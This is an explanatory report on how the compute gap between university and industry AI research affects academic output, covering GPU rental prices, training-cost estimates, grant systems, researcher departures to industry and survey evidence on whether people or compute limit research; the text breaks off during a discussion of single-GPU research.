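# The compute gap between academic and industry AI research and its effect on output

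## What research compute is and why universities have less of it

Compute is the processing power that a piece of research uses. In machine learning it comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw video games. A university group usually works with a handful of GPUs, while the leading AI companies run clusters of many thousands.

Researchers disagree about how much this difference harms science. Some think it keeps universities from doing the most important work and leaves company models without independent scrutiny. Others think people, ideas and data run short well before GPUs do. The dispute raises the question of whether the gap changes what academic groups produce and how much others use their work. It also matters to funders of empirical alignment work, which uses experiments on real models to test whether they behave as intended and to learn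 how to make them do so. These funders have to decide how they should divide a fixed budget between compute and staff.

### Chips, hours and operations

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables. To process a sentence, a computer turns the words into numbers and multiplies them by one table after another. Each multiplication breaks down into many small calculations that do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen cores that each handle complicated tasks quickly. A GPU suits this work far better because it has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation at the same time.

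The standard unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Chip speed is usually measured in TFLOP/s, or trillions of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the market's standard for comparison, peaks at about 1,000 TFLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. Its 2020 predecessor, the A100, peaks at 312. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the peak because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

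Memory matters as well as speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. Training a model in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip has to store running averages and corrections as well as the parameter itself. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs at least 128 gigabytes to train, more than one H100 has. Running the same model takes about 2 bytes per parameter, or 16 gigabytes, which fits easily. A group with a single GPU can therefore run models that it cannot train in the usual way, even given unlimited time.

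Researchers can measure a group's compute by the hardware it owns, the GPU-hours it uses (one GPU busy for one hour, whatever its speed) or the FLOPs it performs, and these measures can give quite different results. Suppose one group owns eight A100s and keeps them busy 30% of the time, which comes to about 21,000 GPU-hours a year. A second group owns no hardware and rents 10,000 hours on H100s over the same year. The second group has no compute when measured by hardware owned, less than half as much as the first when measured by GPU-hours, and about 50% more when measured by FLOPs, because its chips are about three times as fast.

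The literature uses all of these measures. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compares well-known models by the FLOPs used to train them, and conference papers by the peak speed of the hardware each paper reported. According to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), a British government study of future demand converted everything into hours on an H100. That conversion removes the problem of unequal chips but doesn't show how well anyone used the hours.

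### What a GPU-hour costs

Anyone can rent a GPU by the hour, but prices vary widely between sellers. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals from "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting GPUs, averaged $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53, across 36 listings. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reported that in July the same chip rented for $1.38 to $1.49 on marketplaces and small clouds, and for $11.68 to $12.29 on the largest clouds for customers without a contract. For a university that buys only from one of the large clouds, the choice of seller could affect the price more than any change in the market.

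H100 rental prices fell for two years and then leveled off. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists an index price of $6.62 for the second half of 2023, $2.79 for July 2025 and $2.80 for March 2026. But from February to April 2026, H100s for rent without a commitment were sold out, and the range of contract prices rose from $1.50–2.05 in January to $2.10–2.70 in April. A researcher without a contract who needed a machine during those months could not count on getting one at the index price.

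Rental prices for newer chips are higher and less certain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed hourly prices for November 28 of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200 (a version with more memory), $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The last two are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The article does not name the index it used, and SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $3.68 in the spring, so some of the difference probably comes from how the prices were measured. The upward trend is clearer than the exact prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted price of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell to $1.06 for older ones.

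A GPU that is cheaper per hour can still cost more for the same amount of computation. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October one rental firm listed the A100 at $1.35 an hour and the H100 at $2.73. The H100 costs about twice as much per hour but does up to three times the work.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and running a model

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of making a model. The model processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples, to give it a skill or change its behaviour. Inference, which means running a finished model, does not change its parameters.

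A rule of thumb gives the cost of each. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. So for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

running FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × D

The table applies this to some typical jobs, assuming an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed and rents for $3 an hour.

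| Job | FLOPs | H100-hours | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-train a small model (1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $250 |
| Pre-train a mid-sized model (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Pre-train at 10²⁶ FLOPs, a scale that frontier models had passed by 2025 | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $210 million |
| Fine-tune the mid-sized model on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 | $10 |
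| Run the mid-sized model on 1 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.01 | 3 cents |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Generating text one token at a time usually leaves much more of the chip idle than training does, so the last job may take several times more chip time than estimated. But no plausible correction would close the gap of five orders of magnitude between fine-tuning a mid-sized model and pre-training it. The pre-training run would take 14 years on four GPUs.

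Researchers who study a company's model usually pay the company per token instead of renting GPUs. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell sharply in 2026 while GPU rental prices rose, and attributes the drop to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute therefore became cheaper that year for groups that only query models, but more expensive for groups that rent GPUs to train them.

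### Why a project costs more than its final run

At ten dollars, a fine-tuning run is cheap, but a paper seldom relies on just one. Suppose a group wants to show that its new fine-tuning method works. It has to compare the method with, for example, four existing ones on three different models. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. One lucky seed can make a bad method look good, so the group tests all five methods on each model with five seeds, which already takes 75 runs.

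Before that, researchers have to tune each method's settings on each model, or the comparison is unfair to the older methods. Trying ten settings for each combination adds 150 runs. If crashes, bugs and failed ideas account for another 100, the project has taken 325 runs and about 1,100 GPU-hours, or roughly $3,250, to produce a result that someone else can reproduce for $10.

Four GPUs running continuously could do all this in eleven days. If the new method were for pre-training, and each run were the small 83-hour job from the table, the same plan would need 27,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $81,000, or take more than nine months on the same four GPUs. The group would probably cut seeds or comparisons first, which would weaken the paper.

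Estimates of the FLOPs behind a published model normally count only the final training run, so they understate the total compute used to develop it, at both companies and universities.

### The reasons for the gap

Besiroglu and colleagues give four reasons why universities have less compute than companies. The most obvious is funding, because academic groups cannot afford to buy or rent many GPUs. Rapid growth in the compute used for training makes this worse. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a 64-fold increase over a three-year grant. Few academic projects try to match the largest models, but a budget that looked generous in the proposal can still look small by the final year.

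Universities would need engineers as well as money to run large clusters. Once a model is too big for one GPU, someone has to split it across many and keep them supplied with data, using techniques that are hard to design and implement. Hardware also fails during long runs, and often someone has to repair the damage. Companies employ specialists for this work, but Besiroglu and colleagues note that such staff are uncommon in universities. A doctoral project is typically the work of one student or a small team.

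Companies also have easier access to data centres. Several leading industry labs belong to firms that sell cloud computing, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and others have partnerships with such firms. Their researchers often get machines free or for less than the rental prices above, and don't have to write a grant proposal to use them. The company that owns the machines still loses the rent it could have charged a customer.

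The last reason universities have less compute is that academics work on a wider range of topics, many of which need little of it. A theorist, for example, may have no GPUs because the work doesn't require them. Companies concentrate on products, where a small improvement to a well-explored method can justify a very large training run.

This last point makes the gap harder to interpret, because part of it reflects what academics want to do rather than what they lack. It is hard to say how large that part is, since Besiroglu and colleagues list the reasons without weighing them, and scarcity can itself shape preferences. A student who learns in the first year that large experiments are impossible may well become interested in small ones.

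### Grants and queues

Academics who want more compute have to apply for it, often separately for money and for machine time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an essay by two professors who work on scientific computing, describes the American system. In the 2025 fiscal year the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of academic computer science in the United States, kept its total funding steady but made about 20% fewer new grants. The share of proposals that won funding fell from 26% to 19%, which raised the average number of proposals per grant from about four to more than five. Grants cover some of the overhead of administering research, but applicants aren't compensated for the time they spend on failed proposals.

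Some programmes also require universities to commit their own money, facilities or staff before receiving an award, which is easier for rich universities. Short deadlines can have a similar effect. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science, with the first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer argue that such calls may favour institutions that already have teams and administrators, and that early success then funds the next application. They present this as a concern for the field to investigate and do not claim to have measured it.

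Researchers get time on shared American computers through a separate NSF programme called ACCESS. It quickly approves small requests, which are enough for a first project, but puts large ones through competitive review. These rules may change, because the NSF award that supports ACCESS is due to end in 2027. Researchers often can't rent computing instead, since 85% of academic AI researchers in a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite had no budget for cloud computing.

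Even approved projects have to wait for GPUs on a shared machine. Scheduling software holds each job until enough GPUs are free, and jobs that need many at once tend to wait longest. These delays do the most harm when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. In Australia, university AI research is adding to the load on overstretched supercomputers, and academics have had to turn to private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). An inquiry there has also heard that Setonix, the country's top supercomputer, may close if the government does not replace it, according to the headline of Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026).

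Britain's newer public machines had enough capacity for their users during their first phase, but Salmon reports that an official evaluation already found signs that demand is close to capacity. National facilities supply just under a third of the compute that British academics use, according to a survey that probably over-represents users of those facilities.

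## The case that the gap harms research and public scrutiny

People who think the compute gap does serious harm usually argue that important results in AI increasingly depend on large experiments that only companies can pay for. In their view, companies study what is likely to earn money, so questions that matter to the public but not to customers get too little attention, and too few independent researchers check the models that everyone uses. There is evidence for each of these claims, but each also has weaknesses.

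### Experiments that only companies can afford

Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, argue for the first two steps. By their account, academics invented nearly all of AI's core technologies, including AlexNet, the image-recognition network that a University of Toronto team built in 2012. Until 2014, universities also produced more notable models each year than companies did. Costs then rose sharply. In 2017 Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first model based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2023 it was using almost $200 million worth of compute for one model, Gemini Ultra. Klyman and colleagues compare that sum to a university's annual budget and conclude that no university can build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

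But the $1,000 figure also supports the opposing view. The transformer was probably the most influential idea in AI in the past decade, and many universities could have paid to train that model, even with many failed runs. If the best ideas are that cheap to try, academics may not have lost much.

People who think the gap does harm can answer that nobody knew in 2017 how good transformers would become. Finding out took years of increasingly large training runs, mostly at companies. A small group may have an idea but be unable to test whether it still works in a model a thousand times bigger. This limits research on dangerous behaviour in AI systems, since a small model may not be capable of the behaviour.

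Some organisations other than companies can also run large experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations produced a notable share of the large models trained outside industry, and that government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had generous funding and compute. The gap therefore depends partly on what governments choose to fund.

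### Compute as a condition of publishing

Some of the need for large experiments comes from reviewers. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticises the expectation that every paper should include large-scale experiments and extensive ablations, which are repeat runs that each remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. It calls the result a "resource threshold for legitimacy". Someone at a teaching college or in a poor country may have a good idea and a small experiment that isolates why it works, and still not get published. The paper calls on the field to accept such modest experiments.

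If the threshold is partly a habit, reviewers could lower it even if academics got no more compute. But reviewers have reasons for it. Some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones, and ablations help researchers catch mistakes about why a method works.

*Position: The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), defines compute inequality as systematic differences in who can get modern machine-learning compute and at what cost. The ability to run large experiments is concentrated in a few rich labs and regions, and the paper argues that this affects which questions researchers ask, which results they can reproduce and who helps set the research agenda.

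The paper proposes three norms for conferences, funders and model developers. Benchmark tracks for low-compute work would let small groups compete with one another instead of with companies. Mandatory lightweight baselines would make anyone presenting a compute-intensive method compare it with one that needs little compute. Standardised reporting of compute and energy would show how much of each a result required, which would also make the gap easier to study. When Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 519 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, they could work out the training compute for only 109 models.

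These norms would be easy to adopt, but they would mostly change how the field judges small experiments. They wouldn't let anyone outside a company train a frontier model or look inside one. The ICML paper also disputes the common view that cheaper hardware or occasional cloud credits will solve the problem. One reason to agree is that companies can buy the cheaper hardware too, so lower prices can help academics without bringing them closer to the frontier.

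### What companies choose to study

Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to neglect research that has public value but little commercial return. Their examples include models for neglected tropical diseases and low-resource languages, as well as experiments to understand the risks of AI. They also worry that companies will neglect exploratory projects that will probably fail but might open up a new approach. Whether academic topics have shifted is a separate empirical question.

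One objection is that a division of labour can be efficient. Aerospace professors don't build airliners, and few people think aerospace research suffers for it. If companies pay for very large training runs and publish what they learn, academics can spend their time on theory and on unusual ideas with no obvious commercial use. Companies are also better placed to do some kinds of testing, because they can observe how a system behaves in a product with real users. They have a commercial reason to find its flaws, since a more reliable model is worth more.

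This works only if the pursuit of profit leads companies to do enough of the testing the public needs. Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that it does. Customers understand little about AI risks, so they can't easily reward the safer product, and regulators who also lack this understanding struggle to write and enforce safety rules. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on society as a whole, so the company that causes them suffers only part of the damage. Releasing a model first may also be more profitable than testing it for longer. Their argument rests on economic reasoning about incentives, and they did not measure how much testing companies do or how good it is.

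### Independent checks on company models

One argument is that academics are unusually well suited to criticising large models because they don't work for the company that sells the model, and a tenured professor is hard to fire. Academics also build careers by publishing, whereas a company that reports its own model's flaws may reveal trade secrets or damage its reputation. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender and others, some of them Google employees. Google reportedly fired one of those employees over the paper.

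If companies dominate the most compute-intensive work, the people best placed to criticise it will be less involved in it and may also see less of it. Companies have reasons to withhold their code, data and models, because competitors could use them. But they also have reasons to publish, because publishing attracts recruits and investors and can stop a rival from patenting the same idea. Theory alone can't show which reasons are stronger.

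Besiroglu and colleagues tested this by drawing a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers and analyzing the 94 that presented a new machine-learning model. For each paper, they recorded what fraction of the authors worked in industry and whether the team had released the model's code. On average, 27% of a paper's authors worked in industry, and 69 of the 94 teams had released their code.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with other variables, and adjusted for the year and the number of authors. The odds that an all-industry team released its code were about 22% of the odds for an all-academic team. All-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, so the estimate for all-industry teams is about 49%.

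The result is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but very imprecise, since only 25 teams had withheld their code. The reported standard error implies a 95% range for the drop of about 2 to 62 points. The odds of releasing code were also about eight times as high in 2021 as in the earliest year of the sample, a bigger difference than the one between all-academic and all-industry teams.

In the regression, papers with more industry authors came with code less often. The regression has no variable for compute, so it can't show that the compute gap reduces openness. Linking the two also requires the point that industry does most of the expensive work. The sample leaves out research that companies chose not to publish, which probably makes them look more open than they are. It also ends in 2021, before language models became a mass-market product and gave companies more to protect.

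A more basic objection is that critics may need access to models more than they need compute. *Stochastic Parrots* required the freedom to publish, but no model training. Researchers who want to test a commercial model for bias or deception need permission to query it, and perhaps to inspect its parameters, which more GPUs would not provide. Companies have sometimes granted such access through programmes for outside researchers, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 and Meta for its largest OPT model. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend more of these programmes, along with independent audits, so they don't see compute as the only remedy.

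Access on a company's terms is a weak basis for criticising that company. Even with full access to a very large finished model, a researcher would need a great deal of compute to retrain it on different data and find out where a behaviour came from.

### Researchers who leave

Scrutiny also needs people who understand the technology and don't work for the companies that make it, and universities have been losing them. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to official records of their jobs and pay. The share working in industry, defined as anywhere outside higher education, rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Academics under 40 left at the highest rate, which rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

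Companies also recruit researchers before they take a university post. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists and found that the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after their degree fell from around 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. They also compared authors whose papers got into ICLR, a leading AI conference, with similar authors whose papers had similar ratings but did not get in. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, with the largest effect among students and postdocs. Doing well in public research therefore makes young researchers more likely to leave it. For female students, however, acceptance instead raised the chance of getting a tenure-track job.

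It's hard to say how much of this movement is due to compute, but some professors say it matters a lot. Ifanr's *AI Speeds Up Science and Hollows Out Universities* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind because frontier safety research needed the company's data, compute and budget. According to Zhang's *Top US Professors Leave in Droves for OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Giants* (2026), another Chinese article, based on reporting by The Information, Joey Gonzalez, also at Berkeley, said that with industry's resources available he would find it very hard to go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students.

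But industry pay also rose sharply over the same period. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million a year in 2021, against $392,000 for the top 1% in academia (both in 2015 dollars). In 2001 the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. The 2021 gap for one such researcher would rent nearly 60 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each. Neither study separates the effect of compute from the effect of pay, so neither can show that better-equipped universities would keep more of their staff.

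Researchers who leave academia for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university, a fairer comparison than with those who didn't move. Three years later, those in industry were writing about 64% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group, and their patents had risen about sixfold. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms result in about 1,050 fewer public AI papers a year and nearly 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science. They treat these estimates with caution because people who later joined top firms had already been publishing at an increasing rate. If these researchers had sped up in order to get hired, the estimates are too high.

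The loss may also matter less for AI than it appears from the totals. After moving to top firms, researchers published more AI papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth, but less high-impact work in other areas. This evidence suggests that companies still publish a good deal of influential AI research, and that some of the damage is to the rest of computer science.

Paper counts don't measure the loss of independent expertise. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Staff at the labs use models months ahead of anything the public can try. Chandar and Frazier warn that as professors and students join the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. More GPUs for universities wouldn't remove the labs' advantage, because outsiders still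 couldn't run unreleased models.

The worry about losing faculty to AI labs now extends beyond computer science. The dean of Stanford's business school has said that the labs' compute, data and prospective stock-market listings are drawing professors away, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that within a few months in 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economists who study AI's effect on jobs. Their research is meant for decision-makers in government and business, and some observers fear that company backing could affect their approach and proposals.

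Departures would do less harm if people came back or never entirely left. Gonzalez describes a healthy cycle in which professors learn things in industry and return to teach them, but he expects most colleagues now on leave at AI labs to stay there. Akcigit and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier departures, with about 70% of those who left still in industry within five years. Joint posts can also keep professors teaching, but the people Fortune (2025) interviewed disagreed about whether these posts have become rarer.

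Short stays in academia also hurt open-source software, which other researchers rely on. *From Campus to Community Part Two* (Ruff, 2026) points out that the Berkeley labs behind Spark and Ray, two widely used systems for large-scale computing, worked to five-year horizons. Such projects need someone to maintain them until a wider community can take over.

Universities can't outbid companies for star researchers, and some critics think they shouldn't try. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that money is better spent on building strong institutions, such as the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves, because these outlast any one person's career. Shared computers fit that advice fairly well. New York's Empire AI, a $500 million consortium, broke ground on a permanent home in November 2026, according to the University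 at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026). It will still have its machines if a professor leaves for Meta, but it will have to compete with Meta for the engineers who run them.

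## The case that people and data limit research more than compute

Universities need skilled people to get much out of a shared computer, and some researchers think they run short of those people, and of good data, well before they run short of GPUs. Someone has to design each experiment before a GPU can run it. If a group's students already have more ideas than time to test them, another student or engineer makes new experiments possible, while extra GPUs mostly shorten the wait for results.

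People who hold this view also think the usual graphs of AI's compute use are misleading. Micah Musser, then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made this argument in a 2023 article in The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*. Most such graphs draw on a single database of notable models. About three quarters of the 25 newest models in it with compute figures were language models, but a far smaller share of AI researchers work on language models. The graphs therefore describe one unusually compute-intensive part of the field. Musser thought it would be wasteful for the government to buy hardware and repeat what companies were already doing, when neglected areas such as safety research often need less compute.

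### What researchers said in the Georgetown survey

The main evidence for this view comes from a mid-2022 survey that Musser helped to run, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The team asked AI researchers in the United States what held back their work. They listed 27,172 authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Because industry researchers publish less often in these venues, they added 3,894 people with technical AI jobs, found through LinkedIn data. The survey was completed by 410 people, and another 123 answered part of it. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government.

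Gelles and colleagues asked respondents to think of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field and rate how important different resources were to its success. They also asked what respondents would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Other questions covered AI progress as a whole.

| Share of respondents who | People | Data | Compute |
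|---|---|---|---|
| Called it very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| Would spend a doubled budget on it first | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agreed that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Strongly agreed that more of it would drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 44% | 40% |

The top two rows strongly favour people, and respondents' recent decisions mostly fit that pattern. Over the previous two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason, and revisions for lack of researchers were about as common. A shortage of compute seems to make experiments smaller more often than it stops them.

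The bottom two rows fit the view less well. When respondents considered the whole field instead of their own projects, more of them credited compute than credited the number of researchers, although the difference was small for the next decade. The largest rise was for better algorithms, from 31% to 53%, and these do come from people. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, an Australian law firm's summary of CSET's longer report on the survey, quotes a warning that researchers tend to find clever methods more interesting than brute force, so their forecast may reflect the future they would like.

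Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers when Gelles and colleagues surveyed them about compute. Academics had spent significantly less money on compute for their most compute-intensive project, but the difference in GPU-hours was not significant (p = 0.20). Academics more often said that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they weren't significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade. Worry depended more on how much compute people already used than on where they worked. Heavy users were more worried than light users, and heavy users in academia were the most worried.

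In the survey, according to Gilbert + Tobin, 35% of academics called better computing resources an important reason to consider a move to industry, while 70% said the same of better pay. This suggests that GPUs alone would not keep most of them at universities. But the academics who cared most about compute may already have left by 2022, in which case they would have answered as industry researchers or not at all.

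### How reliable the answers are

Fewer than 2% of the 31,066 people on the list replied. A random sample of 410 people would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but this doesn't account for bias in who chose to answer. If staff and compute were equally common as first priorities, people who favoured staff would have had to reply about two and a half times as often as people who favoured compute to produce the survey's result. That's possible with so few replies, but it seems more likely that people who worried about compute were keener to answer questions about it, in which case the survey overstates how common the worry was.

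CSET also gathered 47 replies through professional networks. Adding them changed none of the core results, according to *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET's public archive of the survey's materials. That is reassuring, but we can't learn much from 47 replies about the 98% who didn't reply. Ethics rules prevented CSET from releasing the raw answers, so outsiders can inspect the code but can't rerun the analysis.

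The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a resource can be essential without being scarce. Most researchers would probably also call electricity extremely important to their projects, but few need more of it. The survey's wording also favored talent over compute, since every project needs "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" but many don't need "large amounts of compute".

The question about a doubled budget is better because it asks what people would buy next. It still doesn't show how they would divide the money, since someone might hire one programmer and spend the rest on GPUs. Some people may also want more staff because they want to use more compute. The 52% includes people who would first hire programmers or engineers, and a group that wants to train larger models needs engineers to do it.

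The similarity in GPU-hours is the hardest result to interpret, because the measure ignores chip speed. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower chips. They still prefer GPU-hours to dollars because more respondents could report them and because academics often get discounts on cloud computing. Academics also rely more on machines their university has already paid for, so some may have reported their costs as zero.

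The survey's highest answer option was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", so a pre-training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, which takes about 69 million H100-hours, would have been in the same category as a 600,000-hour project. The survey therefore couldn't measure how much more compute the largest industry projects used. It compares ordinary researchers in the two sectors, and many industry researchers don't work on frontier models. One respondent wrote that academic compute was "multiple orders of magnitude smaller" than at large technology firms. This can be true of the compute the firms own even if a typical employee's project uses no more GPU-hours than a typical professor's.

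The survey is also old, as respondents answered it a few months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Gelles and colleagues concluded that the high cost of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority has probably grown a lot as language models have spread into other parts of AI research.

Later studies give a mixed picture. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics about their computing resources in April of that year, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. The paper takes such scores to mean that some experiments people wanted to run were too expensive. But a score of 3 is only lukewarm, and the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, which may have attracted people with complaints. The results also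 concern only compute, so they can't overturn a ranking that compares compute with staff.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) matches the GPU-hours result more closely. It found no strong correlation between how much compute researchers had and whether they worked in academia or industry, this time within the expensive kind of research that the Georgetown survey mostly missed. However, because it studied published research, it may have missed academics who couldn't afford to work on foundation models and so never wrote a paper about them.

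### Why a real constraint can go unreported

That blind spot is part of a larger problem with asking researchers what limits them, because people choose projects they can finish. A doctoral student might want to study pre-training but have only four GPUs, and so switch in the first year to a topic that needs little compute. Three years later, the student fills out a survey about how often they have rejected a project for lack of compute in the past two years. The student truthfully answers "never", but says that a collaborator would help a lot.

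A hypothetical example shows how far a survey could understate the effect of limited compute. Suppose 40 of 100 academics would train large models if they had the GPUs, and the other 60 would do work that needs less compute anyway. Thirty of the 40 give up early and switch to that kind of work. In a survey, 10 people might then complain about compute, while 90 say they would rather have another colleague. Limited compute would have changed the careers of 40 people, but only 10 of them would report it as a problem.

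Gelles and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of self-selection. In an interview for AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita went further and called adaptation the key to their findings. They think academics with little compute have learned to manage without it, in subfields and projects that suit their means. They add that more compute might still help the next set of researchers or make it possible to solve problems that are now out of reach.

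This explanation could account for why the academics said their access to compute was falling behind their needs, yet were not much more worried than people in industry. But they would also have answered this way if compute mattered little to most of their work. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show what people would have studied with more GPUs. A better test would be to give compute to some research groups at random and track what all the groups work on for several years.

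Adapting to a shortage isn't always a loss. One respondent chose projects that didn't depend on compute or similar resources, and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects" there. If a project that needs less compute is as valuable as the one it replaced, science has lost very little. Researchers also adapt to shortages of people and data. A group that can't hire engineers will avoid projects that need them, and those projects won't show up in a survey either. So adaptation doesn't prove that compute is the main constraint. It probably hides shortages of compute more than shortages of people, though, because researchers can switch to topics that need almost no GPUs, but every topic needs skill.

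The survey is most useful to funders planning for the next year or two, because it suggests that many current academics wouldn't do much with GPUs if they were suddenly given them. It is a poor guide to what students would choose to study if they could count on GPUs throughout their careers.

### Who would use subsidised compute

CSET's warning about public spending follows from the answers of heavy users, who were the people who most wanted extra compute. If a government offered more to everyone, light users might ignore it while heavy users took most of it. In its longer report, as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, CSET says that a policy meant to spread access "could actually backfire" and widen the differences between researchers. CSET recommends combining support for compute with policies that develop talent.

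Figures on existing national computers are consistent with this. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at R1 universities, the American universities with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users of these machines from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Use was uneven even though the machines were offered to the whole country. This doesn't prove that open access favours rich universities, because the imbalance could simply reflect where most computational researchers work.

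How much the warning matters also depends on which inequality a funder wants to reduce. If heavy users at universities get more GPUs, they move further ahead of other academics but closer to industry. A funder who wants independent groups to study very large models might accept that, but one who wants to help small colleges would have to reserve computing time for them and pay for people to help them use it. Several respondents asked for this kind of technical support, because moving a project to an unfamiliar machine takes time and expertise.

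When Gelles and colleagues asked researchers which resources the government could usefully provide, 325 chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Grants can pay for any of the others, so their popularity suggests that researchers want to decide for themselves how to divide the money among compute, data and staff. One respondent worried that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need.

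### The dispute over research on one GPU

By 2026 academics were arguing about whether anyone could still do important work with one or a few GPUs. Tim Dettmers, who runs a university lab that makes AI cheaper to use, gave the most optimistic answer. In *dlab Open Source Week* (2026), he describes doctoral students who can't wait to join a frontier lab because they think academic research has become meaningless. He thinks they are wrong to assume that the future belongs to whoever has the most GPUs. He expects limited resources to lead university labs to produce the most exciting work of the next decade.

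Part of Dettmers's case is that large models now run on cheap hardware. He reports that his lab's software can run a 125-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, the kind found in an ordinary desktop computer. The software stores each parameter in far fewer bits than usual. At 1.5 bits per parameter, a setting the lab used for a smaller model, 125 billion parameters would take up about 23 gigabytes instead of 250.

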